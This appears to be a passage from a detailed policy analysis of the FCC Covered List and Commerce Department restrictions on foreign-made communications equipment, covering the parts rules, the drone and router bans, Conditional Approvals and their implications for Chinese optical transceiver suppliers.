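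The order also created the procedure for halting imports of listed equipment that already has approval. The FCC first applied it to a large group of products on June 26, 2026. According to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026), the agency barred imports of nearly all equipment from companies it had listed in 2024 or earlier, including Huawei, ZTE and Hikvision. Owners may keep using equipment they already have. The think tank calls this a revocation of the old approvals, but the FCC describes the procedure as a limit on import and marketing, which is milder than revocation.

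The June ban spared recent additions to the list, such as foreign-made routers and the products of the Chinese drone maker DJI. This is mildly reassuring for transceiver buyers, since it suggests that the FCC doesn't intend to cut off approved models soon after a listing. Huawei's older models could still be imported for more than three and a half years after the ban on its new ones, but for most of that time the FCC had no procedure for stopping them. The FCC used its new procedure six months after the procedure took effect, so the next company might get much less time than Huawei did.

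Hikvision is challenging the October 2025 order in the same appeals court. The FCC replied that the company has no standing to contest the rule on modular transmitters (Dreid, 2026, *Hikvision Lacks Standing In FCC Fight, DC Circ. Told*). In June, Hikvision argued that Congress never gave the FCC power to pull approved equipment off the market (Dreid, 2026, *FCC Overstepping Authority In Device Denials, Hikvision Says*). The case was still pending when the FCC issued its June import ban.

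Both the FCC and Hikvision can cite the 2021 Act. It forbade the FCC to withdraw old approvals in the 2022 rules, but it also provides that nothing in the Act stops the agency from withdrawing them through other rules. The FCC can argue that Congress deliberately left this option open. Hikvision can answer that Congress did not authorize such withdrawals just by declining to forbid them. If Hikvision wins, Chinese transceivers that are already approved will be considerably less likely to lose their approval.

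### Chips and other parts

The July 2026 order extended the rule on radio modules to "logic-bearing" hardware, which covers nearly all digital chips. The FCC reasoned that a company able to tamper with a whole device could do similar harm through one chip inside it, and that antivirus software and firewalls generally can't detect a backdoor in a chip.

The rule bars a device containing a listed company's chip only if the FCC would have refused the device if that company had made all of it. Huawei's listing covers all its telecommunications equipment, so a Huawei chip disqualifies any new telecommunications device. If a company's listing covered only one product, its chips would disqualify only new products of that type.

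The rule took effect on October 13, 2026. It applies only to new authorizations and exempts applications that were already pending. The FCC estimated that compliance would cost industry up to $300 million at first and $40 million a year after that. It put the security benefits at more than $1 billion a year but did not calculate them.

*Covered List Roundup* reports that the FCC began enforcing the rule within two weeks, blocking two products from sale because they contained parts from HiSilicon, Huawei's chip subsidiary. It also notes that there is no central list of the companies whose parts trigger the rule, so manufacturers have to trace every listed company's subsidiaries and affiliates themselves.

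Under the existing rule, a new transceiver with a HiSilicon chip would probably be ineligible, whether Innolight or an American company assembled it. This is now a small problem for the big Chinese suppliers, because they buy their signal processors from Broadcom and Marvell. It would grow if pressure from Beijing to use domestic chips led them to buy from Huawei.

### What the July 2026 order decided and what it only proposed

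The same document contains both final rules and many proposals, and commentators have sometimes confused the two. In August, *FCC 26-50 extends US tech controls to chips, optical transceivers* (Li, 2026) described an "emerging framework" that covers software, design ownership and place of production, although the FCC was still seeking public comment on much of it.

| Subject | Decided | Only proposed |
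|---|---|---|
| Parts from named companies | New devices may not contain their logic-bearing hardware, under the condition described above | A ban on devices containing any of their parts, or their software and firmware |
| Changes to a named company's approved products | The company must seek full certification for every change | |
| Disclosure of parts | | Applicants would submit a list of parts with the maker and origin of each |
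| Products in a banned category | | All of them would need certification, even those made in the United States |
| Duration of approvals | | Approvals would expire after a fixed term |

Several of the proposals could affect the transceiver market more than the final rules do. If approvals expired, the exemption for existing models would eventually end. If every product in a banned category needed certification, American-made transceivers would also no longer be able to use the simpler supplier's declaration. The disclosure rule would cost less, at up to $10,000 per device for hardware by the FCC's estimate.

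The FCC also turned down a suggestion from David Feith and Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, to bar parts from any company that a foreign adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. That would include every manufacturer based in China, so it would have covered Innolight without naming it. The FCC found little evidence to support the idea and "enormous practical challenges", but reserved the right to return to it.

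### Why the rules don't reach Innolight

The rule on parts and the June ban on older models apply only to companies named on the list. The July order covers parts such as transceivers, but their main Chinese makers, Innolight and Eoptolink, were not on the list in August 2026. That is why Lee and Cheng could report in September that Chinese transceivers had avoided the new curbs. The limits on changing approved models also apply to banned categories, but transceivers are not yet one of them.

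A category ban on transceivers would trigger the limits on changes but not the rule on parts. The FCC said in July that a company is not identified on the list just because it makes a product in a banned category. Innolight could therefore lose the right to sell new transceivers under a category ban without becoming a named company.

| | Naming Innolight | A category ban on foreign-produced transceivers |
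|---|---|---|
| New Innolight modules | Barred, wherever it makes them | Barred if foreign-produced |
| New Eoptolink modules | Allowed | Barred if foreign-produced |
| New Coherent modules from Malaysia | Allowed | Barred without an exemption |
| Other companies' new transceivers with Innolight logic-bearing parts | Barred | Depends on where the transceiver is produced |
| Main way out | The government reverses its finding | A Conditional Approval |

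If the list named Innolight, the wording of the entry would determine which other companies' products were affected. An entry for "optical transceivers produced by Innolight" would not bar a new Cisco switch that came with Innolight modules, because a switch isn't a transceiver. An entry for all of Innolight's communications equipment, like the one for Huawei, probably would. Cisco could then sell the switch with empty sockets, unless the optics were built into the same package as the switch chip.

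Whether a ban on a named company covers a module also depends on who "produced" it. The FCC weighs all the circumstances, including who controlled the design, development, manufacture and assembly. It counts a device as a listed company's product if that company assembled it, even from approved parts. An Innolight module with a Marvell processor and Lumentum lasers would still count as Innolight's, and a module that Innolight built to an American customer's design almost certainly would too.

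It is less certain whether the ban would cover modules that an American factory makes under license from Innolight. The FCC says it does not intend a design's origin alone to decide this. Eagle Electronics, a US module maker, wants the FCC to exempt such products explicitly if the American company controls the design, signs the firmware and blocks any other source of updates. Its competitor Telit Cinterion wants nearly the opposite, a definition that includes anyone who designs a device, supplies it or signs its firmware. Eagle's version would fit the security argument better, since the most plausible attack on a transceiver depends on control of its firmware. It would also let Innolight earn money from the American market after a ban.

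If the government named only Innolight and Eoptolink, the two big Chinese transceiver suppliers, smaller Chinese brands could take their business until the government named them too. A notice that combined named companies with a category ban would prevent that, and the FCC has issued one before. Its December 2025 notice listed all foreign-made drones and, separately, communications and video surveillance equipment from drone makers that Congress had singled out. A similar notice on transceivers could bar new foreign-made models and also bring Innolight and Eoptolink under the rules on parts.

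## The Commerce Department restriction shelved during the trade truce

Before the FCC began its draft, the Commerce Department had been working on its own restrictions on Chinese equipment in American data centers. It shelved the plan after the United States and China agreed to a trade truce in October 2025. The department's legal powers over foreign technology are broader than the FCC's in most respects.

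### Commerce's power over foreign technology

Commerce's power comes from Executive Order 13873, which President Trump signed in May 2019 under a law on international economic emergencies. According to Sherman (2026), in *Another Misstep in U.S.-China Tech Security Policy*, a transaction in information and communications technology has to meet two conditions before Commerce can block it:

- **The supplier:** a "foreign adversary" owns, controls or has jurisdiction over the company that designed, made or supplied the technology. Commerce's 2021 regulations named China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela.
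- **The risk:** the transaction creates an undue risk of sabotage, an undue risk of catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure or the digital economy, or some other unacceptable risk to national security.

Innolight would meet the condition on suppliers wherever it built its modules, because China has jurisdiction over the company. An American company's subsidiary in China would probably meet it too. The power therefore fits the security argument about compelled suppliers better than a rule based only on the maker's nationality or only on where the product is made.

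In March 2022 Commerce set up the Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services to apply the order. It belongs to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls. The office examines products and intelligence, consults other agencies and recommends that the commerce secretary impose either a ban or conditions. It can act against one company or a class of transactions. For a class, it normally publishes a proposal, collects comments and issues a final rule.

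The office has imposed restrictions only twice. In June 2024 it barred sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, and in January 2025 it completed a rule on connected vehicles, which exchange data with outside networks.

The vehicle rule shows how slow this route can be. Commerce published the proposal in September 2024 and the final version less than four months later. The rule bars companies with close enough ties to China or Russia from selling connected cars in the United States. It also bars imports of those companies' connection hardware, and imports or sales of their software for connections and automated driving. The software ban starts with model year 2027 and the hardware ban with model year 2030, or on January 1, 2029 for parts without a model year. Hardware importers got almost four years to find other suppliers. A transceiver rule published in December 2026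 with the same delay would take effect in late 2030.

### The plan for data centers

In the fall of 2024, the Biden administration signaled that it would use the same power on cloud computing and data center products, according to Law360's *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept* (2026). It aimed to propose a rule that November. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket* shows that by 2025 the target had been pushed back to September of that year.

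The Trump administration initially kept the plan. Its Bureau of Industry and Security promised Congress new rules to restrict Chinese access to American "cars, telecom networks, drones, and data centers" in *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). It asked for 59 percent more money than it had received in 2024, but planned to keep funding for the technology supply-chain program at about its previous level.

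Commerce's next regulatory agenda contained a new item called "Networking Equipment and Services in Data Centers", which Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) lists separately from the cloud computing rule. Commerce never published the text of the rule, so the item's title is the best public evidence of what the plan covered. Transceivers, switches and routers are all networking equipment, so the rule would probably have applied to them. If so, it would have covered more kinds of equipment than the FCC's draft. The word "services" suggests that it might also have covered work such as remote maintenance.

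It is unclear how far the plan had got. The agenda put it at the "final rule stage", but Commerce was planning an interim final rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026). An agency can issue that kind of rule without a prior proposal and collect comments afterward, so the label is weak evidence that the draft was nearly finished. Reuters reported that Commerce had sent its drone restrictions to the White House for review, but reported no such step for the data center rule.

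### The truce and the measures Commerce shelved

In the October truce, China agreed to delay export restrictions on rare-earth minerals, and the United States suspended its Affiliates Rule, which had extended export restrictions to many subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The rule had taken effect in September 2025 on one day's notice (Timura and Toussaint, *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, 2026).

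Neither commitment concerns Chinese products sold in the United States, but Commerce also stopped work on restricting them. On February 12, 2026, Reuters reported that the administration had shelved several measures before a summit planned for April, including restrictions on sales of Chinese equipment for US data centers (*Trump pauses China tech bans ahead of Xi summit*, The Standard, 2026). Unnamed sources told Reuters that the decisions were part of an effort to avoid antagonizing Beijing after the truce.

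Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, gave Reuters a plausible reason why the freeze went beyond these two commitments. She said Beijing had made clear that it would not consider relations stable if Washington kept adding export controls and "other restrictive tech measures". China could also respond with new limits on rare earths.

The truce explains only part of the delay. Two of the sources said Commerce Undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler had held up the measures for much of 2025, saying they needed support from the White House and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. After the truce, two sources said, the office's leaders told staff to "focus on Iran and Russia".

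In January 2026 the administration pushed out the office's director, Liz Cannon, according to a Reuters story that Air Freight News ran as *Trump administration pushes out official*. One source told Reuters in February that her successor, the political appointee Katelyn Christ, could revive some of the measures if relations with China worsened after the summit.

Officials did not publicly confirm the freeze. Commerce told Reuters that it was using its powers against risks from foreign technology and would continue to do so. The White House did not respond. Earlier, the bureau had said that the staffing changes would strengthen the office. The same day as the February story, Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026) published a letter in which senators complained that the Commerce office's work had stalled and that expected rules on trucks and drones had not appeared.

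David Feith, who served in both Trump administrations, warned that American data centers could become "remotely controlled islands of Chinese digital sovereignty". His warning applies more to switches and management systems than to transceivers, which cannot open outside connections by themselves.

The data center rule is still on Commerce's July 2026 agenda, but as a long-term action, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*. That means the department expects no regulatory action on it within 12 months.

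The administration has not frozen every technology measure aimed at China. In June it was still holding back trade restrictions that an interagency panel had approved against more than 100 Chinese companies, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. But in November it issued new rules to restrict remote access to advanced American chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

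Commerce extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule from November 9, 2026, to January 10, 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026). If the FCC published a transceiver ban in December, it would come only weeks before the suspension is due to end. Officials who want another extension would have a reason to delay the ban, though others might prefer to threaten it for leverage.

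### How the Commerce and FCC routes differ

| | Commerce | FCC |
|---|---|---|
| Reason a product is covered | Its supplier has ties to a foreign adversary | It is on the Covered List, by company or by category |
| What the agency can restrict | Purchase, import, installation and use, including services | Import and marketing, mainly of new models |
| Public comment | Usually before a rule takes effect, but an interim final rule can come first | Not required before a listing |
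| Start of the ban | The agency can phase it in, as it did for vehicles | Immediate for new approvals |
| Ways to permit some products | Conditions or specific authorizations | Exemptions written into the entry, or Conditional Approvals |

The biggest difference for data centers is Commerce's power over use. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* describes the department's authority as covering any "acquisition, importation, transfer, installation, dealing in, or use" of the technology. Sherman notes that the order is forward-looking and does not direct Commerce to review past events. The wording suggests that Commerce could not penalize Microsoft for having bought Innolight modules in 2024 but could perhaps order it to stop using them. Neither the Kaspersky ban nor the vehicle rule required anyone to remove hardware.

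Commerce can also allow a transaction on conditions. For example, it could let data centers keep buying Chinese transceivers if they encrypted every link or held the firmware signing keys themselves. The router company TP-Link sought this kind of arrangement, suggesting ways to meet Commerce's security concerns without a ban, according to two sources who spoke to Reuters.

A Commerce rule would also avoid two of the legal objections to a transceiver listing. Commerce would not have to show that a module in a private data center is "communications equipment" under the 2019 Act, or that the Act permits bans on whole categories. But it could not restrict a transceiver just because it was made abroad, so its authority would not normally cover modules from an American or Japanese company's factory in Thailand.

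### Why the FCC acted where Commerce stopped

The Law360 article argues that the FCC is sidelining Commerce's technology office. From the start of Trump's second term to August 2026, the office imposed no new restrictions, while the FCC listed foreign-made drones, routers, power inverters and robots. Commerce had considered rules on all four.

The FCC has also taken up much of what Commerce shelved:

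| Measure that Commerce shelved | Related action at the FCC |
|---|---|
| Ban on sales of TP-Link routers | Ban on all new foreign-made consumer routers, March 2026 |
| Restrictions on Chinese data center equipment | Reported draft ban on new Chinese transceivers |
| Bans on China Telecom's US operations and on the US internet business of China Unicom and China Mobile | Plan to stop US carriers from connecting to listed companies, and to bar some of those companies from running US data centers |
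| Ban on sales of Chinese electric trucks and buses | No comparable listing |

There are several explanations for the use of the FCC route. *Tip of the Spear* (Goel, Inman and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the law firm Holland & Knight, lists four advantages: a wide range of devices need FCC approval, the agency can act quickly, it can exempt trusted products, and its actions are likely to hold up in court. A listing usually follows the security finding by one business day. It is also hard to overturn, because the FCC has argued that companies must ask the commissioners to review a listing before they can go to court.

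Reuters's account suggests that the data center rule was waiting for political approval, so a faster procedure would probably have made little difference. Commerce planned to issue it as an interim final rule, and its one-day notice for the Affiliates Rule shows that the bureau can move quickly when its leaders want to.

The Law360 article also mentions turmoil and departures at the bureau, and lawyers' speculation that the office was too cautious for the administration. The departures may have made matters worse, but Cannon left after the office had changed its priorities.

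The truce explains why Commerce stopped but not why the FCC kept going. The FCC banned new foreign-made routers less than six weeks after Reuters reported that Commerce had shelved its TP-Link ban. According to Morgan Lewis, the FCC's ban was based on a finding by a group that the White House had convened. The White House therefore did not oppose router restrictions in general, even while it was preparing for a summit with Xi.

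One possible reason is that the FCC's category bans do not name China, whereas a Commerce rule has to identify a foreign adversary, which makes it harder for Beijing to overlook. No official has given this reason publicly. It also applies less well to transceivers, because a ban that exempted many non-Chinese suppliers would clearly be aimed at China.

Industrial policy is another likely reason. The FCC can restrict products from friendly countries and then ask their makers to move production. Morgan Lewis notes that companies seeking a Conditional Approval for routers must submit a plan to establish or expand manufacturing in the United States. Commerce's order was not designed for that purpose. The White House's November remark about jobs and factories fits this explanation. However, a transceiver ban that automatically exempted American and allied suppliers would give those suppliers less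 reason to leave Malaysia or Thailand.

The drone case is weaker evidence that the administration prefers to act through the FCC, because Congress had set a deadline for a security finding on certain drones. Commerce withdrew its drone proposal on January 9, 2026, less than three weeks after the FCC's listing. It may have done so partly because the listing made the proposal less necessary, although Reuters linked the withdrawal to the wider freeze.

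The two agencies can also work together. In May 2025 the FCC asked for comments on listing connected-vehicle technology that Commerce had already found dangerous, as *How the FCC's Public Notice on Connected Vehicle Technologies Could Reshape the Covered List* describes. Commerce could make a similar finding about transceivers, and the FCC would then have to act on it.

The Law360 article suggests that lawsuits and industry opposition could weaken the FCC's position and return the lead role to Commerce. A Commerce rule could take longer and give data center buyers more chance to comment, but it could also apply to Chinese modules they had already installed.

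## The bans on foreign-made drones and routers

The FCC stopped approving new foreign-made drones in December 2025 and new foreign-made consumer routers in March 2026. These were its first two bans on whole categories of products, and they introduced the kinds of exemptions that a transceiver ban would probably use.

### From two Chinese drone makers to all foreign drones

Congress had given the FCC until December 23, 2025, to list equipment from DJI and Autel, two Chinese drone makers, unless a national security agency objected. The industry expected that listing, but on December 22 the FCC listed every drone produced outside the United States. The law firm Wiley noted in *In Unexpected, First-Of-Its-Kind Action* (2025) that few people had anticipated such a broad ban.

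The National Security Determination, attached to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025), gives both security and industrial reasons for the ban. Officials warned that foreign drones could spy on Americans, send data abroad or stop working after a malicious update, and they were particularly worried about the World Cup and the Olympics. They also wanted an American drone industry that could meet wartime demand. The security reasons depend partly on foreign laws that can compel companies to cooperate, which are a much greater concern in some countries than in others. The industrial reasons better explain why the ban also covers drones from Switzerland.

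The listing also covers "critical components", including cameras, motors, batteries, flight controllers and their software. Officials left the list open-ended. But Steptoe's *FCC Adds Drones to the Covered List* notes that drones are the only one of the four banned categories whose listing explicitly includes components. If the FCC follows its more recent practice, a transceiver ban would cover only finished modules.

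DJI and Autel face stricter terms than other foreign makers. The ban applies to their drones even if they move production to the United States or license their technology to an American company.

### Exemptions after the fact

The FCC began narrowing the drone ban 16 days after publishing it. In the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Exemption of Certain Uncrewed Aircraft* (2026), the agency exempted two groups of products at the request of the Department of War:

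- **Drones and parts on the Pentagon's "Blue UAS" list.** The Pentagon has tested their cybersecurity and checked that they comply with laws against buying drones from certain countries.
- **Drones and parts that count as "domestic end products"** under the rules for federal purchasing.

Both exemptions were due to end on January 1, 2027, but in July 2026 the FCC (2026) extended them by a year. By then it had also exempted toy drones, including those with foreign parts, probably in a revision dated June 15.

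If the FCC also made a transceiver ban too broad at first but corrected it within 16 days, the mistake would do little harm, because buyers could keep ordering approved models. But the toy drone exemption took almost six months, and a delay that long could hold up a new generation of transceivers. The government also had an existing list of vetted drones, while there appears to be no such list for transceivers.

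### DJI's lawsuit and the withdrawn approvals

In February 2026, DJI (2026) asked the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court to overturn its listing. It argued that the FCC had exceeded its legal authority, skipped required procedures and violated the Fifth Amendment, which protects property and due process. In March, the FCC (2026) asked the court to dismiss the case as premature because agency staff had made the listing and the commissioners had not yet reviewed it. DJI (2026) replied in April that the listing was a final order that immediately stopped the company from selling new products.

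There appears to be no public report of a ruling on that question. Autel has appealed only to the commissioners, and Wiley notes in *FCC Drone Ban Update Roundup* (2026) that they have no set deadline to answer. If the FCC's argument succeeds, Innolight could wait a long time for a judge to consider a transceiver ban.

Winning a case against another agency might not lift the FCC's restrictions either. In August, DJI welcomed a decision in its separate case over the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, but DRONELIFE (2026) reported that the FCC's restrictions remained in place. Innolight is also on the Pentagon's list.

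The drone ban also shows that companies that rush to get approvals before a listing can still lose them. According to *FCC Drone Ban Update Roundup*, private certification bodies learned in January 2026 that the FCC had revoked some DJI and Autel approvals issued shortly before December 22. The FCC did not announce which ones. A Chinese transceiver maker that registered many versions of a module just before a ban might therefore lose those approvals. The precedent is imperfect, because DJI and Autel were covered as companies, and a transceiver that used a supplier's declaration would have no FCC grant to revoke.

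### Which routers the ban covers

The FCC (2026) listed "routers produced in a foreign country" on March 23, 2026. The attached determination limits the entry to consumer-grade devices that are intended mainly for homes and that customers can install themselves, although the entry's wording alone seems to cover the large routers in data centers and telephone networks too. National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Consumer Routers to Banned Equipment List* (2026) concludes that this limit appears to exclude business and industrial equipment.

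The scope of a transceiver ban could also depend more on the definitions attached to the determination than on the entry on the list. For example, a definition based on speed could limit the ban to modules of 3.2 terabits per second and above.

### Volt, Flax and Salt Typhoon

To support the router ban, officials cited three hacking campaigns that the US government attributes to China. American agencies had described them in earlier public documents:

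- **Volt Typhoon** broke into critical infrastructure, including energy and water systems. The Justice Department said in January 2024 that most of the routers the group had hijacked to hide its traffic were Cisco and Netgear models so old that they no longer received security updates.
- **Flax Typhoon** used a network of hijacked routers, cameras and other devices. According to a September 2024 advisory from the FBI and other agencies, a Chinese company controlled the network, which contained more than 260,000 devices.
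- **Salt Typhoon** broke into telephone companies and other networks around the world. A September 2025 advisory describes attacks on large network routers, often through known flaws in products from American companies such as Cisco.

These campaigns show that insecure routers are dangerous, but they are weak evidence for a rule based on where a router is made. The hackers mostly exploited ordinary software flaws and did not need a backdoor installed at the factory. Moving production to the United States would not fix those flaws. Salt Typhoon's main targets were not consumer routers, so the ban would not have covered them.

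The foreign origin of the hacked routers also proves little, because nearly all consumer routers are made abroad. If 98 percent of routers were foreign-made and hackers chose their targets at random, about 98 percent of the hacked ones would be foreign-made. To show that foreign production adds risk, officials would have to compare foreign routers with American ones, and hardly any American ones exist.

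Officials also cited an October 2024 Microsoft report on hackers who used compromised routers to guess customers' passwords. Microsoft said TP-Link, a company founded in China, made most of those routers. This does not justify banning a router that a Taiwanese company makes in Vietnam, though it may justify examining TP-Link.

The determination's other argument is stronger. Officials wrote that the United States "can no longer depend on foreign nations for router manufacturing" and named a supply chain disruption as one of two unacceptable risks. This argument doesn't depend on any router being compromised. It would also be easier to make for transceivers, since there is plenty of evidence that American data centers depend on Chinese suppliers but no public case of a malicious Chinese module.

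### What counts as "foreign-produced"

Morrison Foerster applies the same test to all the category bans: whether a product is a "domestic end product" under the federal purchasing rules. The drone exemption uses that test, but the router determination uses a different one.

Under the purchasing rules, a product must be manufactured in the United States, and American-made components must make up more than 65 percent of its component costs. The threshold rises to 75 percent for goods delivered from 2029, about when Morgan Stanley expects data centers to install 3.2-terabit modules widely.

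The rules waive the component requirement for products that are "commercially available off the shelf", meaning that companies sell them in large quantities and offer them to the government unchanged. These products must still be manufactured in the United States, though Morrison Foerster's summary could give the impression that they all count as domestic. The exception may be of little use for a new transceiver, because a model that needs approval before anyone can market it in the United States will usually not have sold in large quantities yet, unless it is already on sale abroad.

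Suppose a company assembles an 800-gigabit transceiver in Texas from these parts:

| Part | Cost | Where it is made |
|---|---|---|
| Signal processor | $140 | Taiwan |
| Lasers and modulators | $120 | United States |
| Lenses and fiber connectors | $50 | China |
| Photodetectors and amplifiers | $40 | United States |
| Circuit board and microcontroller | $30 | Thailand |
| Case | $20 | United States |
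| **All parts** | **$400** | |

The American parts cost $180, or 45 percent of the total, so the module fails. If every part except the signal processor were American-made, the American share would be $260, or exactly 65 percent, and the module would still fail because the share has to be more than 65 percent. If the company instead replaced only the processor with an American-made one at the same price, the share would be $320, or 80 percent, and the module would pass. A processor designed by an American company but made abroad doesn't count toward the share, because the test depends on where the part is made.

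In its drone exemption, the Department of War describes the test slightly differently, as 65 percent of the cost of the *finished product*. If assembly and testing add $100, the module with the American processor fails, because its domestic share is $320 out of $500, or 64 percent. The department cites the purchasing regulation as its source, so the regulation's version should prevail, but a transceiver maker would want the FCC to confirm that.

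For routers, "production" includes any major stage of making the device, including manufacturing, assembly, design and development. National Law Review notes that a router designed in an allied country could therefore count as foreign even if every unit is built in the United States. On the other hand, the FCC has said that foreign components alone do not make an American router foreign, unless one of them is a radio module that is itself on the Covered List. The two tests can give opposite results for the same transceiver:

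| Transceiver | Purchasing test, without the off-the-shelf exception | Router test |
|---|---|---|
| Designed and assembled in Texas, Taiwanese processor | Foreign | Probably domestic |
| Designed and assembled in Texas, American processor | Domestic | Probably domestic |
| Designed in Taiwan, assembled in Texas, American processor | Domestic | Probably foreign |
| Designed in Texas, assembled in Thailand, American processor | Foreign | Foreign |

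American module makers would probably prefer the router test, because it would let them keep buying chips from Taiwan. Under either test, they would need exemptions for modules they assemble in Asia.

### How Conditional Approval works

The Department of Homeland Security can also grant Conditional Approvals, but all those up to September 9, 2026, came from the Department of War.

For routers, the application form asks for:

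- the company's owners, including anyone with 5 percent or more, and the nationality of its directors and top executives
- any influence or financial support from a foreign government
- every component and its country of origin
- who owns the design and who controls software updates
- why the company does not make the router in the United States
- a detailed plan, with deadlines and planned spending, to start or expand production there

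Successful applicants must report on their plans every quarter. Router approvals last up to 18 months, and a company that wants an extension must show what progress it has made. The guidance sets no deadline for the government's decision and includes no appeal process.

Much of the form would be relevant to the security case against transceivers, especially the question about who controls software updates. The production plan is less relevant to security. A promise by Coherent to build another factory in Texas would not make a module from its Malaysian factory safer, though the promise could reduce American dependence on imports.

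### Who has received one

By September 9, according to the FCC (2026), 21 companies had approvals for routers, 18 had them for drones or drone parts, and one had an approval for robots. Some router approvals cover one or two models, but others cover whole product lines:

| Company | Approval granted | What it covers | Approval ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netgear | April 14, 2026 | Its main consumer lines | October 1, 2027 |
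| Eero, owned by Amazon | April 22, 2026 | Its main lines and the routers for Amazon's satellite service | October 31, 2027 |
| Arcadyan | June 12, 2026 | Routers for AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon | December 12, 2027 |
| SpaceX | July 27, 2026 | Starlink routers | January 17, 2028 |
| ASUS | September 9, 2026 | Most of its home lines | March 6, 2028 |

EnGenius Technologies, which was not on the September list, later also received approval, according to Telecompaper's *FCC awards conditional exemptions to Zyxel and EnGenius consumer routers*.

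Most of the router makers that have won approval are American or Taiwanese, and none appears to be based in mainland China. *Another big name gets the green light to keep selling foreign-made routers* (Oberoi, 2026) calls TP-Link "a notable holdout", and *Asus routers gain FCC's 'Conditional Approval' for sale in the US* (Tom's Hardware) describes it as locked out. TP-Link has moved its headquarters to California, but that has not been enough so far. The government has not published its reasons, and it is unclear whether it rejected an application from TP-Link, is still considering one or never received one.

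This pattern suggests that Coherent, Lumentum and Fabrinet's customers could probably get approvals for transceivers made in Southeast Asia, but Innolight probably could not, wherever it built its factories.

The waiting times varied widely. Netgear and the network equipment maker Adtran received approvals 22 days after the router ban began, but ASUS waited 170 days. The first drone approvals took 85 days. Some of the difference may be due to when the companies applied, which is not public.

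A wait like ASUS's could be expensive for a data center company. Suppose the company plans to buy 10,000 new modules a week from an American supplier that makes them in Malaysia. A 22-day wait would delay about 31,000 modules, which is fewer than a cluster of 10,000 accelerators would need at Meta's ratio of modules to accelerators. A 170-day wait would delay about 243,000, enough for five or six such clusters. The company could use approved models in the meantime, if it could find enough of them.

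### Waivers for approved models

The FCC issued its waiver for router software updates on the day of the router ban. Quirk (2026), in *FCC Expands "Covered List" To Include Foreign-Manufactured Consumer Routers*, notes that even routine updates might have been illegal without it. The FCC didn't issue a similar waiver for drones until January 21, 2026, a month after the drone ban.

The router waiver originally ran to March 1, 2027, but the FCC extended it to 2029. Transceiver buyers could reasonably expect a similar waiver.

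Because of parts shortages, the FCC granted the narrower relief for hardware changes first to AT&T and then to the members of NCTA, the main cable industry association, as Law360's *FCC Grants ISP Biz Waiver On Router Hardware For 1 Year* reports. The waiver also covers members of ACA Connect, which represents smaller providers, according to Telecompaper's *FCC issues Covered List waiver for ISP-modified internet routers*.

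In these cases the buyers, not the manufacturers, obtained the relief. Microsoft or Google could request similar relief if a Chinese supplier needed to replace a scarce chip in an approved transceiver.

### Supply, prices and American production so far

The router ban seems to have caused little immediate disruption in shops, mainly because existing models stayed on sale. One analyst cited by National Law Review had predicted this but expected more disruption for new models. The approvals for Netgear, eero and ASUS have since removed much of that risk for their customers.

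No published figures appear to isolate the effect of either ban on prices. The effect would be hard to isolate for routers, because the parts shortages could have raised prices even without a ban.

There is also little evidence of new American production. When the ban began, Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers* (2026) noted that nearly all consumer routers came from abroad. Four months later, Hively's *There isn't a single consumer Wi-Fi router that is 100% American-made* (2026) found that no model was entirely American. But that standard is stricter than either of the government's tests, and four months is too short to build a factory and its supply chain. The White House credits the FCC's bans with new jobs and investment, but the production plans are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this the companies had already intended.

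The first router approvals expire in October 2027, when the government will have to decide whether to extend them for companies that have fallen behind. Its treatment of drone makers suggests it may be flexible. Their approvals were supposed to end on December 31, 2026, but in July the Department of War removed the end date for companies that keep to their production plans.

### Households and hyperscalers

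The exemption for approved models protected router buyers from most of the disruption, because a household can use an old router for years and lose little. It would protect AI data centers for a shorter time, since the companies building them need huge numbers of modules at once and usually want the fastest ones.

Hyperscalers are more like AT&T, which buys routers in bulk for its customers and can ask the FCC for help. They also have enough money to make a supplier's production plan credible. A transceiver maker might get Google or Microsoft to promise to buy a new factory's output for several years, but few router makers have a customer that could make that promise.

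A ban would be harder to enforce on transceivers than on routers. Customs officers and retailers can check a consumer router's FCC identification number, but most transceivers probably don't have one because they rely on a supplier's declaration instead. The FCC would therefore depend heavily on importers to determine where a transceiver was made and whether an exemption covered it.

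## The bans on foreign-made power inverters and robots

On July 28, 2026, a week before Reuters reported the transceiver draft, the FCC (2026) added foreign-produced power inverters and "advanced robotic devices" to the Covered List. A group of security agencies convened by the White House had sent the FCC its two findings the day before.

As with transceivers, the press learned of the inverter ban in advance. Merino (2026) reported on June 30, in *The FCC seeks to ban Chinese inverters over grid disruptions concerns*, that the FCC was drafting a rule against new foreign models. The ban was in force four weeks later. The transceiver draft has gone four months without a notice. Since the FCC can move faster than that, politics is a more likely cause of the delay than paperwork.

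According to PV Tech's *US government bans foreign-produced inverters*, the final ban was also much wider than the draft Reuters had described, because it covered inverters from every country, not only China. *FCC's ban on imports of Chinese advanced robots, power inverters* (Chi, 2026) says that after the listing, the FCC was expected to exempt many non-Chinese suppliers. Reuters's sources described the transceiver plan in almost the same terms. But by September 9 only one robot company and no inverter maker had a Conditional Approval, so transceiver suppliers might also have to apply and wait.

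### What an inverter does and what officials feared

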